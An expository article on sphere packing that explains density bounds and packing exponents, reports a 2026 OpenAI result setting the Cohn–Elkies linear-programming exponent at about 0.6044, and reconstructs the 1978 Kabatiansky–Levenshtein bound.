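# OpenAI's 2026 upper bound on sphere packing in high dimensions

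## What is sphere packing, and why does density shrink so fast as dimensions are added?

Sphere packing is the problem of arranging equal, non-overlapping balls so that they fill as large a share of space as possible. Arranging coins on a table is a two-dimensional version, and packing oranges in a crate is a three-dimensional one. Mathematicians also study the problem in higher dimensions, such as eight, a hundred or a million. They know the exact answer for only five choices of dimension. For the rest, they have only lower bounds, which are densities that some packing reaches, and upper bounds, which are densities that no packing can exceed. On 1 August 2026, the AI company OpenAI published a proof, found by one of its unreleased models, that lowers the upper bound in high dimensions. The rate at which this bound falls as dimensions are added had not improved since 1978, according to OpenAI's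 *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, the collection that contains the proof.

### Balls, density and bounds

A point in d dimensions is a list of d real numbers (x₁, …, x_d), called its coordinates. The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. This formula is Pythagoras's theorem in the plane, and mathematicians use it to define distance in higher dimensions. The ball of radius r around a point is the set of all points within distance r of it. We can't picture more than three dimensions, but the same arithmetic still works. Long lists of numbers are also common, and Okounkov (2022), in *The magic of 8 and 24*, gives the example of a photo on a phone.

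The packing density is the fraction of space that the balls cover. Because space is infinite, this is defined as the limit of the fraction covered inside one large ball as that ball grows without bound. For some unusual packings, the fraction does not converge. In *A conceptual breakthrough in sphere packing*, Cohn (2016) handles these by using, roughly, the highest value to which the fraction keeps returning, and cites a theorem of Groemer that some packing attains the best possible density. Δ_d denotes this greatest density in dimension d.

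Enlarging a packing doesn't change its density, because the balls and gaps grow by the same factor. We can therefore fix the radius at 1/2, as OpenAI does, and describe a packing as a set of centres that are all at least 1 apart. The density is then the number of centres per unit of volume times the volume of one ball. Vanoni, Guo and Torquato (2026) use the same formula in *Analysis of Conjectural Improvements to Minkowski's Lower Bound*, where they call the density the "packing fraction".

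A lower bound on Δ_d needs only one good packing, or a proof that one exists. The proof of an upper bound has to cover every possible arrangement. The two bounds can be far apart. For dimension 36, Cohn's tables list a packing of density 0.0000006 and an upper bound of 0.00003, so in 2016 that bound did not rule out a packing about 52 times as dense.

### The five solved dimensions

| Dimension | Greatest density | As a decimal | A packing that reaches it |
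|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | segments end to end |
| 2 | π/√12 | 0.9069 | hexagonal packing |
| 3 | π/√18 | 0.7405 | stacked oranges |
| 8 | π⁴/384 | 0.2537 | E8 lattice |
| 24 | π¹²/12! | 0.00193 | Leech lattice |

In one dimension a ball is a segment, and segments laid end to end cover the line. In the plane, balls are discs, like coins on a table. If the coins are lined up in rows and columns, each sits in its own square and covers π/4 of it, about 78.5 per cent. Shifting every other row sideways by half a coin's width lets the coins settle into the gaps between their neighbours. Each coin then touches six others, and the spacing between rows falls to 0.866 of what it was, so the density rises to 0.785/0.866, or about 0.907. Proving that no other arrangement is denser is harder than this calculation, and Cohn credits Thue with the solution.

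In three dimensions the densest packing is the one grocers use for oranges, with each layer resting in the hollows of the layer below. Kepler conjectured this in 1611, and Thomas Hales announced a huge computer-assisted proof in 1998 (Murtagh, *OpenAI cracks the hidden math*). Gauss had proved it in 1831 for lattice packings, in which the centres form a regular grid and adding the coordinates of any two centres gives another centre. Hales's theorem also covers irregular packings. His proof was extraordinarily difficult to check, but mathematicians eventually verified all of it in formal logic.

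The next solved case is dimension eight, partly because of a numerical accident that Okounkov describes. Take all points whose eight coordinates are whole numbers with an even sum. Nearest neighbours in this grid are √2 apart. The point (1/2, 1/2, …, 1/2) is at least √(8/4) = √2 from every grid point, so a second copy of the grid fits into the holes, and the two copies form the E8 lattice. With seven coordinates the holes would be too small, and with nine they are slightly too big, so half of the balls can slide along an axis without hitting the other half.

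Maryna Viazovska proved in March 2016 that no sphere packing in eight dimensions is denser than the E8 lattice packing. Within a week, she and four colleagues were adapting the proof to the Leech lattice in dimension 24. Mathematicians working with AI tools have since formalised both proofs so that a computer can check them, as EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) reports. Aubrun's June 2026 seminar notes, *Sphere packings in higher dimension (after Boaz Klartag)*, give the five values in the table as the complete list of known maximum densities.

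Knowing the best packing in one dimension helps little in finding the best in the next. Stacking the best layers from the dimension below gives the densest packing in two and three dimensions, but by dimension ten it no longer does. The record densities fall steeply but unevenly, from 0.373 in dimension 6 to 0.0996 in dimension 10 and 0.0034 in dimension 20. They rise once, between dimensions 23 and 24, because the Leech lattice in dimension 24 is so dense.

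### Why balls fill so little of a high-dimensional space

The volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions is

v_d = π^(d/2) / Γ(d/2 + 1).

Γ, the gamma function, extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. When d is even, Γ(d/2 + 1) is the factorial of d/2, so v_4 = π²/2 and v_6 = π³/6. Going up by two dimensions multiplies the volume by 2π/d, where d is the new dimension. That factor is above 1 when d is at most 6 and below 1 when d is larger. It keeps shrinking as d grows, so the volume eventually falls faster than exponentially.

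| Dimension | Volume of a ball of radius 1 | Share of a cube that its inscribed ball fills |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.14 | 0.785 |
| 3 | 4.19 | 0.524 |
| 5 | 5.26 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 2.55 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 0.026 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 100 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |

This follows from how distance is defined, since a point is in the ball of radius 1 only if the squares of its coordinates add up to at most 1. With a hundred coordinates, a typical one can be no larger than about a tenth in size. In the cube around the ball, each coordinate can be anywhere from −1 to 1 regardless of the others, and nearly all of the cube's volume lies towards the corners, outside the ball.

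The last column of the table is also the density of the most obvious packing, with one ball in each cell of a cubic grid. The holes in this packing grow as dimensions are added. In a cube of side 1, the inscribed ball has radius 1/2, while the corners are √d/2 from the centre. In four dimensions that distance is exactly 1, which leaves room for another ball of the same size at each corner. As *Basic Understanding of Condensed Phases of Matter via Packing Models* (2018) points out, adding those balls doubles the density, from 0.308 to 0.617, and gives what many believe to be the best packing in that dimension. In a hundred dimensions the corners are 5 from the centre, but the ball's radius is still 0.5.

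### A density that is always within reach

A short argument shows that packings far denser than the grid exist in high dimensions. Suppose we keep adding balls of radius r until no more fit. Every point of space must then lie within 2r of some centre, because a point at distance 2r or more from every centre could be the centre of another ball that overlapped none of the others. So if all the balls double in radius and keep their centres, they cover all of space.

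Doubling the radius of each ball multiplies its volume by 2^d. The enlarged balls cover all of space, possibly several times over, so the original balls must cover at least a fraction 2^(−d) of it. This proves that Δ_d ≥ 2^(−d).

The argument guarantees a density of only 25 per cent in the plane and 12.5 per cent in three dimensions, well below the 91 and 74 per cent that the best packings reach. Quanta Magazine's *To Pack Spheres Tightly, Mathematicians Throw Them at Random* makes this comparison for three dimensions and adds that the baseline is valuable because it holds in every dimension. The guarantee is strong in high dimensions. With centres at least 1 apart, a density of 2^(−d) means 1/v_d centres per unit of volume. For d = 100, that is an average of about 4 × 10³⁹ centres in each cube of side 1, where the cubic grid has one.

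The argument does not show where to put the balls. *Order and disorder in energy minimization* (2010) notes that in high dimensions it is hard even to tell whether a given packing has room for another ball. According to Aubrun, nobody can write down an explicit lattice with density above 2^(−d) when d is large. Later work has raised the lower bound, most recently by a factor proportional to d², but the bound still contains the factor 2^(−d).

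### Exponents, and what o(1) hides

Because densities in high dimensions shrink roughly geometrically, mathematicians compare bounds by their rate of shrinkage. They write a bound in the form

2^(−(α + o(1))d)

and α is its packing exponent. Each added dimension multiplies such a bound by about 2^(−α). The doubled-radius argument gives a lower bound with α = 1, a factor of one half per dimension. For an upper bound a larger α is stronger, since it pushes the ceiling down faster. The 1978 bound has α = 0.59905576 and OpenAI's has α = 0.6044, so the truth now lies between a factor of 0.5 and a factor of about 0.658 per dimension.

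The symbol o(1) stands for any quantity that tends to zero as d grows. Its job is to absorb factors that are large in themselves but small on an exponential scale. An upper bound that Blichfeldt proved in 1929, which Aubrun quotes, is a convenient example:

Δ_d ≤ ((d + 2)/2) · 2^(−d/2).

In dimension 1,000, the factor in front of Blichfeldt's bound is 501, or about 2^9. Spreading that 9 over 1,000 dimensions lowers the exponent from 0.5 to 0.491. The same calculation gives 0.443 in dimension 100 and 0.49998 in dimension one million. The exponent therefore approaches 1/2, and the o(1) term covers the difference. The d² in the newest lower bound is a million in dimension 1,000, but it doesn't change the limiting exponent of 1 either.

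A bound stated with o(1) doesn't give a number for any particular dimension. Of two such bounds, the one with the better exponent is guaranteed to be stronger only in sufficiently large dimensions, and may be weaker in dimension 50 or 500.

In high enough dimensions, small differences in α have a large effect. Ignoring the o(1) terms, raising α by 0.001 divides an upper bound by 2^(0.001d), which is 2 in dimension 1,000, about 1,000 in dimension 10,000, and about 10³⁰ in dimension 100,000. *Packing, coding, and ground states* (Cohn, 2016) explains this sensitivity geometrically. Moving all the centres of a packing 1 per cent further apart lowers the density by a factor of 1.01^d, which is already about 21,000 in dimension 1,000. By the same reasoning, a change of 0.001 in α corresponds to a change of only 0.07 per cent in the spacing of the balls. Any slight looseness in an argument about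 distances therefore becomes an exponential loss in the density bound it proves, which helps explain how upper and lower bounds can be so far apart.

### The Fourier transform

A proof of an upper bound must cover all packings at once, including irregular ones. OpenAI's proof uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves.

Let f be a function that assigns a number to each point x of d-dimensional space, with f(−x) = f(x). A wave in that space has a direction and a frequency, and a single list of d numbers, ξ, records both: the wave is cos(2π x·ξ), where x·ξ means x₁ξ₁ + … + x_dξ_d. To measure how much of this wave f contains, multiply f by the wave and add up the result over all of space:

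f̂(ξ) = ∫ f(x) cos(2π x·ξ) dx.

The new function f̂ is the Fourier transform of f. (The general definition uses a complex exponential instead of the cosine, but the two agree for symmetric functions.) At ξ = 0 the wave is constant, so f̂(0) is the total of f. For well-behaved functions, applying the same formula to f̂ gives back f, so f(0) is the total of f̂.

A function that is never negative can have a Fourier transform that is negative in places. For example, let f equal 1 between −1/2 and 1/2 on the line and 0 elsewhere. Then f̂(0) = 1. At frequency 1, exactly one full wave fits inside the interval, so its positive and negative parts cancel and f̂(1) = 0. At frequency 3/2, the negative parts outweigh the positive, and f̂(3/2) is about −0.21.

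The Fourier transform of a Gaussian, the bell curve of statistics, is also a Gaussian. In d dimensions, the function e^(−tπ|x|²), where |x| is the distance from the origin and t is any positive number, has the transform t^(−d/2) e^(−π|ξ|²/t). Increasing t makes the function narrower and its transform wider. When t = 1, the function is e^(−π|x|²), which is its own Fourier transform.

That trade-off between narrow and wide is an example of a more general difficulty. It is easy to make a function f zero at chosen points, or to do the same for its transform f̂, but hard to do both at once, because every change to f alters f̂ everywhere. Cohn identifies this as the obstacle behind Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics, and it also makes good upper bounds on packing density hard to find.

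## What did OpenAI prove, and how much tighter is the new bound?

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of Astra, its next major model. The sphere-packing result was listed first, and others covered error-correcting codes, group theory and the theory of computation. OpenAI summarised the sphere-packing result as "new upper bounds on sphere-packing density down to the Cohn–Elkies threshold". Murtagh's Scientific American article of 17 September described it as breaking a "48-year-old barrier".

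That barrier is the exponent of the bound that Kabatiansky and Levenshtein published in 1978. Mathematicians later improved the bound, but only by factors that the o(1) term absorbs. OpenAI's result is the first improvement to the exponent, so The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* is slightly too broad in calling the result the first improvement since 1978 to the general upper bound on density.

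### The theorem

OpenAI's main theorem concerns a method that Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003 for proving upper bounds on packing density. The method needs an auxiliary function, a function on d-dimensional space that satisfies certain conditions on its signs and those of its Fourier transform. Every auxiliary function gives an upper bound on the packing density in that dimension, but some of these bounds are useless. For example, *High-dimensional sphere packing and the modular bootstrap* (Afkhami-Jeddi, Cohn and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple auxiliary function that proves only that the density is at most 1, which is true by definition.

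The Cohn–Elkies linear program is the problem of finding the auxiliary function with the smallest number. LP_d denotes that smallest value in dimension d, so Δ_d ≤ LP_d. Theorem 1.1 in OpenAI's paper gives its rate of decay:

LP_d^(1/d) → √(e/(2π)) as d → ∞.

Taking the d-th root of a bound turns it into an average factor per dimension. OpenAI proved that this factor for LP_d converges to about 0.6577 as d grows. In dimension 24, LP_d equals the density of the Leech lattice, 0.00193, and its 24th root is about 0.771. In dimension 1,024, the value that Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues computed corresponds to a factor of about 0.672.

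Written with a packing exponent, the theorem becomes

Δ_d ≤ LP_d = 2^(−(0.6044005… + o(1))d),

where 0.6044005… is ½ log₂(2π/e).

Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues had already predicted this value. They computed LP_d in dimensions up to 4,096 and extrapolated to an exponent of 0.6044, give or take 0.0001. They also guessed the exact formula because it was simple and fitted the data, though they wrote that they had "no great faith" in it. They had neither a proof nor a heuristic derivation of the exponent. OpenAI's theorem confirms both the number and the formula.

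After rescaling, the bound from an auxiliary function is the volume of a ball of radius R/2, where R is the distance beyond which the function is never positive. A smaller R gives a better bound. OpenAI showed that the smallest possible R is about √d/π when d is large. The volume of the ball is v_d(R/2)^d, and by Stirling's approximation, the d-th root of v_d is about √(2πe/d). Multiplying that by R/2, which is about √d/(2π), gives the constant √(e/(2π)). The d cancels, so the bound is roughly this constant raised to the power d.

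The same radius appears in a second theorem in the paper, about functions that equal plus or minus their own Fourier transform and are zero at the origin. The sign-uncertainty radius is the smallest radius beyond which such a function can stay nonnegative. OpenAI proved that this radius is (1/π + o(1))√d in both the plus and minus cases, as mathematicians had also conjectured.

### How much lower the ceiling is

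Ignoring the o(1) terms, each added dimension multiplies the 1978 bound by 0.6602 and the new bound by 0.6577. The exponents, 0.59905576 and 0.6044005, differ by about 0.00534, so in dimension d the new leading term is smaller than the old one by a factor of about 2^(0.00534d).

In dimension 100 that factor is about 1.45, since the leading terms are 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. It doubles roughly every 187 dimensions, reaching about 40 in dimension 1,000 and about 10¹⁶ in dimension 10,000.

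For a fixed number of sphere centres per unit of volume, the new theorem lowers the upper bound on the distance between them by only 0.37 per cent in high dimensions. Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues had expected a small gain in the decay rate, but they could not explain why the 1978 bound came so close to the best bound the linear program can give.

### Why these are not bounds for dimension 100 or 1,000

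The factors of 1.45 and 40 compare leading terms, which are not upper bounds on their own. In dimension 24, for example, 2^(−0.6044d) is about 0.000043, but the Leech lattice packing has density 0.00193, about 45 times as much.

Because the theorem gives a limit, it guarantees only that for any number slightly above 0.6577, such as 0.66, Δ_d is below that number to the power d in every dimension from some point on. The 1978 exponent gives a factor of 0.6602, which is too large to imply the 0.66^d bound. OpenAI's proof works "for every sufficiently large" dimension but doesn't calculate how large that is.

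The o(1) terms approach zero slowly, as numerical work shows. The table uses the exponents that Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues computed for the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound and for the linear program. The last two columns show how many times smaller the linear program's bound is, first from these computed values and then from the limiting exponents alone.

| Dimension | Kabatiansky–Levenshtein exponent | Linear program exponent | Computed factor | Factor from leading terms |
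|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.41947 | 0.46101 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| 128 | 0.47947 | 0.50432 | 9.1 | 1.6 |
| 256 | 0.52023 | 0.53589 | 16 | 2.6 |
| 1,024 | 0.56553 | 0.57370 | 330 | 44 |
| 4,096 | 0.58508 | 0.59120 | 34 million | 3.9 million |

Even in dimension 4,096, the linear program's exponent of 0.59120 is below the old limiting exponent of 0.59906. In dimension 1,024, its bound is about three billion times as large as 2^(−0.6044d). Most of that discrepancy comes from a small error in the radius. The computed value of R, 10.446, is 2.6 per cent larger than √d/π, which is 10.186, and that excess compounds over 1,024 dimensions.

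In every row of the table, the linear program also beats the Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound by more than the leading terms imply. These figures date from 2020, before OpenAI's theorem, but nobody had proved that the advantage in the exponent lasts as the dimension grows. It shrinks from 0.042 in dimension 64 to 0.006 in dimension 4,096, and the figures did not rule out that it would keep shrinking to zero. OpenAI proved that it levels off at about 0.00534.

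Better bounds for a particular dimension still come from calculations in that dimension. Zubrilina (2026) published such bounds in *Improved lattice-packing bounds in small dimensions* in October, nearly three months after OpenAI's announcement. From dimension 17 upwards, the paper compares them with Cohn–Elkies values estimated from the 2020 data. The estimated value in dimension 64 is 1.313 × 10⁻⁹, nearly 600 times the leading term of OpenAI's bound.

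Zubrilina's own bounds apply only to lattice packings. They use the fact that a lattice cannot have too many short vectors, which allows the auxiliary function to be positive on a short interval where the Cohn–Elkies conditions forbid it. This lowers the bound by 18 per cent in dimension 32 and by 1 per cent in dimension 64. In sufficiently large dimensions the modified program does not improve on the original, so the exponent stays the same. OpenAI's result does change the exponent, but it gives no numerical bound for any of the dozens of dimensions where Zubrilina's method helps.

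### A better ceiling, and the limit of a method

Theorem 1.1 gives an exact limit, so OpenAI had to prove both an upper and a lower bound on LP_d. It proved the upper bound, LP_d ≤ (0.6577 + o(1))^d, by constructing auxiliary functions that reach this rate. No packing is denser than LP_d, so this is also the new upper bound on packing density.

The other inequality is that LP_d is at least (0.6577 − o(1))^d. It covers every possible auxiliary function, so none can give an exponent better than 0.6044. This limit is the "threshold" in OpenAI's announcement. A better function could still improve the factors hidden in o(1). Without this inequality, mathematicians would have had good reason to keep searching for better auxiliary functions, as they did after Cohn and Yufei Zhao showed that the linear program is always at least as strong as the 1978 bound.

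The linear program can overestimate the greatest packing density, so a limit on the bounds it can prove is not necessarily a limit on packings. *Epi* (2026), a paper about an AI research agent, gives examples in dimensions 10 and 11. In each dimension, the agent found a value that LP_d cannot go below. Cohn and two colleagues had already used a different method, which takes account of triples of centres, to find an upper bound on packing density that is lower than the agent's value in both dimensions. The greatest density must therefore be strictly less than LP_d, and no auxiliary function can give a bound equal to it.

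OpenAI's theorem leaves open whether the maximum packing density falls at the exponential rate 0.6577 or faster as the dimension grows, and whether another method could prove a tighter bound.

Vanoni and colleagues have since used the theorem to study what a packing at the new bound might look like. They work with the dual of the linear program, a companion problem with the same best value. Instead of an auxiliary function, one chooses a hypothetical statistical pattern of distances between centres. The pattern must have no two centres closer than 1 and must satisfy two other conditions that every real packing satisfies. They show that fairly simple patterns meet these requirements at densities of 2^(−(0.6044005… + o(1))d). Mathematicians have only conjectured that, in high dimensions, meeting the requirements guarantees that a matching packing exists, and nobody has found packings that match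 these patterns.

### No new packing

OpenAI's result narrows the gap between the bounds by lowering the upper bound. It contains no new arrangement of balls, and the best lower bound for high dimensions still has a packing exponent of 1.

OpenAI also did not solve the packing problem in any further dimension. That would require an upper bound exactly equal to the density of some packing, which a statement about rates of decay cannot provide. The linear program's best bound matches the densest packing in dimensions 1, 8 and 24, and almost certainly in dimension 2, but it seems unlikely to do so in any other dimension. Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues found strong numerical evidence for this in the other dimensions up to 250. They calculated how many neighbours each ball would touch, on average, in a packing that met the bound. The number was impossibly large in every dimension except 180, 181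 and 192, where they don't expect a match either.

OpenAI proved that some dense packings cannot exist. For example, the 1978 bound allowed packings of density 2^(−0.602d) in arbitrarily high dimensions, but the new theorem rules them out beyond some dimension. The news article *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* (Harvey, 2026) accurately describes the improved limit as "how tightly equal objects fit in many dimensions", but a reader could easily take this to mean that Astra had found a way to fit the objects more tightly.

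## How did the 1978 bound work, and why did it last 48 years?

Between 1929 and 1975, the packing exponent of the best upper bound rose only from 0.5 to about 0.52. Kabatiansky and Levenshtein raised it to 0.599 in 1978. They proved an upper limit on how many well-separated points fit on a sphere, then converted that limit into a bound on packings. Mathematicians later sharpened both steps, but only by constant factors.

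### The exponents from 1929 to 1978

Blichfeldt's 1929 bound has exponent 0.5. Rogers lowered the bound in 1958 without changing the exponent, by 23 per cent in dimension 24 and 26 per cent in dimension 120, based on the values listed in Sardari and Zargar (2020), *New upper bounds for spherical codes and packings*. Sidel'nikov (1974), *New bounds for densest packing of spheres in n-dimensional Euclidean space*, then improved the exponent to a value usually quoted as about 0.5096. The Math-Net.Ru profile *Sidel'nikov, Vladimir Michilovich* dates this result to 1973 and describes it as the first improvement since 1929, which is true only of the exponent.

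Levenshtein (1975), in *Maximal packing density of n-dimensional Euclidean space with equal balls*, reached 0.5237. He derived this from an improved bound on how densely equal circular caps can be packed on a sphere's surface. Kabatiansky and Levenshtein (1978), in *On Bounds for Packings on a Sphere and in Space*, used the same method with a much better bound for the sphere.

| Year | Bound | Packing exponent | Factor per dimension |
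|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Blichfeldt | 0.5 | 0.7071 |
| 1974 | Sidel'nikov | about 0.5096 | 0.7024 |
| 1975 | Levenshtein | 0.5237 | 0.6956 |
| 1978 | Kabatiansky–Levenshtein | 0.5991 | 0.6602 |
| 2026 | OpenAI | 0.6044 | 0.6577 |

The step in 1978 was about 14 times as large as the one in 2026.

### Delsarte's method on the sphere

A spherical code is a set of points on the unit sphere in which any two points are at least an angle θ apart, as seen from the centre. Let A(d, θ) be the largest number of points such a code can have in dimension d. For example, A(3, 60°) = 12, which is also the largest number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping.

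Philippe Delsarte invented a way of bounding the size of error-correcting codes in 1972. *Sphere packing bounds via spherical codes* (Cohn and Zhao, 2012) reports that Delsarte, Goethals and Seidel adapted it to the sphere, and that Kabatiansky and Levenshtein did so independently. The method calculates one sum in two ways.

Suppose a code has N points on the unit sphere. For any two of its points x and y, x·y is the cosine of the angle between them, so it equals 1 when x = y and is at most cos θ otherwise. Choose a function g on the interval from −1 to 1, and add up g(x·y) over all N² ordered pairs, including those with x = y.

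The first condition is that g(t) ≤ 0 whenever t lies between −1 and cos θ. Pairs of different points then contribute at most zero to the sum. The N pairs with x = y contribute g(1) each, so the sum is at most N·g(1).

The other requirement uses the Gegenbauer polynomials, a family with one polynomial for each degree. In dimension d, and up to scaling, the first few are

P₀(t) = 1, P₁(t) = t, P₂(t) = t² − 1/d.

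For any set of points on the sphere, the sum of P_k(x·y) over all ordered pairs is never negative. When k = 1, this sum is the squared length of the vector obtained by adding all the points together. For higher k it is a sum of more complicated squares. Now require that

g = c₀P₀ + c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + …

with c₀ positive and no other coefficient negative. The first term contributes c₀N² to the sum and the others contribute at least zero, so the sum is at least c₀N². Combining the two estimates gives c₀N² ≤ N·g(1), and therefore

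N ≤ g(1)/c₀.

Both requirements are linear in the coefficients, so finding the best g is a linear program. Any g that meets both requirements gives a valid bound, however we found it.

For example, when θ = 90°, cos θ = 0, and a suitable function is g(t) = t(t + 1), which is negative or zero from −1 to 0. Its expansion in Gegenbauer polynomials is 1/d + P₁ + P₂, so c₀ = 1/d. Since g(1) = 2, the bound g(1)/c₀ shows that a code whose points are at least 90° apart has at most 2d points. This bound is exact because the 2d points at distance 1 from the origin along the axes, in both directions, form such a code.

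### Smaller angles need higher degrees

In 1979 Levenshtein found polynomials that generalise this example, and they give the same exponent as those of 1978. For a sequence of angles, one for each whole number k, they have the form

g(t) = (t + 1)(t − cos θ)·h(t)²,

where h has degree k − 1. The sign requirement then holds automatically: between −1 and cos θ the first factor is not negative, the second is not positive, and a square cannot be negative. The difficulty is in choosing h so that all the Gegenbauer coefficients come out nonnegative, and an identity for orthogonal polynomials, the Christoffel–Darboux formula, makes this possible. The resulting bound, as Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues present it, is twice a binomial coefficient:

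A(d, θ) ≤ 2·C(d + k − 1, k).

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. Setting k = 1 gives θ = 90° and the bound 2d again. In three dimensions, k = 2 gives an angle of 63.4° and a bound of 12. The corners of a regular icosahedron attain this bound.

In high dimensions a small k covers only angles very close to 90°. With k = 2 in dimension 1,000, for instance, the angle is 88.2°. To reach a fixed smaller angle, k has to grow in proportion to d. Afkhami-Jeddi and colleagues give the limiting ratio of k to d, here called ρ, as

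ρ = (1 − sin θ)/(2 sin θ).

Stirling's approximation then turns the binomial coefficient into an exponential:

(1/d) log₂ A(d, θ) ≤ (1 + ρ) log₂(1 + ρ) − ρ log₂ ρ + o(1).

The code term is the right-hand side without the o(1). It is zero at 90°, where the bound is 2d and doesn't grow exponentially. It increases as the angle shrinks and the sphere has room for more points.

### From a sphere to a packing

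A geometric argument connects spherical codes to packings. Sardari and Zargar attribute this argument to Sidel'nikov, so the bound on codes was the main new result in 1978.

The argument starts with a packing of density Δ in d dimensions, again with balls of radius 1/2, and a larger ball of radius R placed at random. The larger ball has (2R)^d times the volume of a packing ball, so on average it contains Δ(2R)^d packing-ball centres. In some position it must contain at least that many, and we keep those centres.

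These centres lie inside a ball, but the code bound applies to points on a sphere. Kabatiansky and Levenshtein's version of the argument gets them there by adding a dimension. Imagine the d-dimensional ball as the flat base of a dome in d + 1 dimensions, and lift each centre straight up until it meets the dome. Lifting cannot bring two points closer together, so they are still at least 1 apart. On a sphere of radius R, two points at distance 1 make an angle θ at the centre, where sin(θ/2) = 1/(2R). The lifted points therefore form a spherical code with angle θ, and there are at most A(d + 1, θ) of them:

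Δ(2R)^d ≤ A(d + 1, θ).

Since 2R = 1/sin(θ/2), this becomes

Δ_d ≤ sin^d(θ/2)·A(d + 1, θ).

The inequality is useless in low dimensions. In the plane with θ = 60°, it proves only that the density is at most 12/4 = 3. In high dimensions the factor sin^d(θ/2) shrinks exponentially, and the bound becomes strong.

### Choosing the angle

We can now put the code bound into the geometric inequality. Taking logarithms and dividing by d gives

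(1/d) log₂ Δ_d ≤ log₂ sin(θ/2) + (1 + ρ) log₂(1 + ρ) − ρ log₂ ρ + o(1).

The extra dimension in A(d + 1, θ) disappears into the o(1). Written out in θ, the packing exponent is

α(θ) = −log₂ sin(θ/2) − ((1 + sin θ)/(2 sin θ)) log₂((1 + sin θ)/(2 sin θ)) + ((1 − sin θ)/(2 sin θ)) log₂((1 − sin θ)/(2 sin θ)).

The first term comes from the geometry. A smaller angle means a larger ball, with more centres inside it, so this term favours small angles. The other two terms are the code term with its sign reversed. Together they favour large angles, because fewer points then fit on the sphere.

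At θ = 63° we have sin θ = 0.8910, so ρ = 0.0612. The pieces are then:

- (1 + ρ) log₂(1 + ρ) = 1.0612 × 0.0856 = 0.0909
- −ρ log₂ ρ = 0.0612 × 4.0312 = 0.2466
- the code term, which is their total, 0.3374
- log₂ sin(31.5°) = log₂ 0.5225 = −0.9365

The last two sum to −0.5991, so the packing exponent is 0.5991. In dimension 1,000, the proof uses polynomials with k around 61, and the code bound allows roughly 2^337 points. The ball that collects the centres has radius R = 0.957, slightly less than the smallest allowed distance between two centres.

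Other angles give the following.

| Angle θ | Code term | log₂ sin(θ/2) | Packing exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50° | 0.6503 | −1.2426 | 0.59223 |
| 60° | 0.4014 | −1.0000 | 0.59859 |
| 62° | 0.3582 | −0.9572 | 0.59900 |
| 63° | 0.3374 | −0.9365 | 0.59906 |
| 64° | 0.3172 | −0.9162 | 0.59900 |
| 65° | 0.2974 | −0.8962 | 0.59882 |
| 70° | 0.2062 | −0.8019 | 0.59569 |
| 80° | 0.0653 | −0.6376 | 0.57228 |
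| 90° | 0 | −0.5000 | 0.50000 |

The best angle is 1.0995 radians, or 62.997°, and moving one degree either way changes the exponent by only about 0.00006. At 90° the method gives 2^(−d/2) times a factor proportional to d, which matches Blichfeldt's bound except for the size of that factor. Almost all of the improvement in the exponent from 0.5 to 0.599 therefore depends on good bounds for codes at angles well below 90°.

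The decline below 63° comes from the code bound. Another inequality of Sidel'nikov's limits a code with a small angle by comparing it with a code at a larger angle. Applied to the 63° bound, it lowers the code term at 60° from 0.4014 to 0.4009, which makes the packing exponent 0.5991, the same as at 63°. Cohn and Zhao explain that this correction works at every angle below 63° and always gives the same packing bound as 63°.

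### What mathematicians improved after 1978

Levenshtein's polynomials of 1979 lowered the bound by a constant factor, about 3 in the dimensions up to 120 for which Sardari and Zargar list values. Cohn and Zhao then improved the geometric step. They thought it unnatural that the argument went up a dimension, so they pushed each centre straight outwards from the middle of the large ball to its surface instead of lifting it onto a dome.

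Pushing points outwards along rays doesn't change the angles between them, so Cohn and Zhao needed to show that those angles were already at least θ. Two centres at least 1 apart, both within R of the middle, make the smallest angle when they are both on the rim and exactly 1 apart. That angle is θ. The argument fails if R is greater than 1, because two centres can then lie on the same ray and end up at the same point. But R = 0.957 is small enough, so

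Δ_d ≤ sin^d(θ/2)·A(d, θ) for θ ≥ 60°.

In the plane at 60°, the bound falls from 3 to 1.5, which is still useless because density can't exceed 1. In high dimensions, the packing bound shrinks by the factor by which the code bound grows when one dimension is added. That factor averages 2^0.3374, or 1.2635, so the packing bound falls to 0.79 of its previous value. The figure is a geometric average over dimensions because k must be a whole number, and at a fixed angle the code bound rises unevenly as d increases.

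Sardari and Zargar found a constant factor that applies in every sufficiently high dimension. They started from an auxiliary function Cohn and Zhao had built from their geometric argument. For two points x and y, this function adds up g(cos φ) over every position of the large ball that contains both points, where φ is the angle between x and y measured at the ball's center. When x and y are at least 1 apart, φ is at least θ, so every term is negative or zero.

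But the method only needs the total to be negative or zero, so Sardari and Zargar made the ball slightly larger. Some contributions became positive, but the negative ones still outweighed them. The density bound is proportional to 1/R^d, so even a tiny increase in R helps. Enlarging R by a fraction c/d divides the bound by about e^c. They proved that the bound falls to 0.4325 times its previous value in high dimensions, which corresponds to c of about 0.84. For dimensions of 2,000 or more, they gave the explicit factor 0.4325 + 51/d, which is 0.458 in dimension 2,000.

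Their numerical results were better than their theorem. The table gives some of the upper bounds on density that they list.

| Dimension | Rogers, 1958 | Kabatiansky–Levenshtein, 1978 | Cohn–Zhao geometry | The same with Levenshtein's 1979 polynomials | Sardari–Zargar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2.46 × 10⁻³ | 2.93 × 10⁻² | 2.64 × 10⁻² | 8.46 × 10⁻³ | 3.19 × 10⁻³ |
| 60 | 2.17 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.22 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.32 × 10⁻⁸ |
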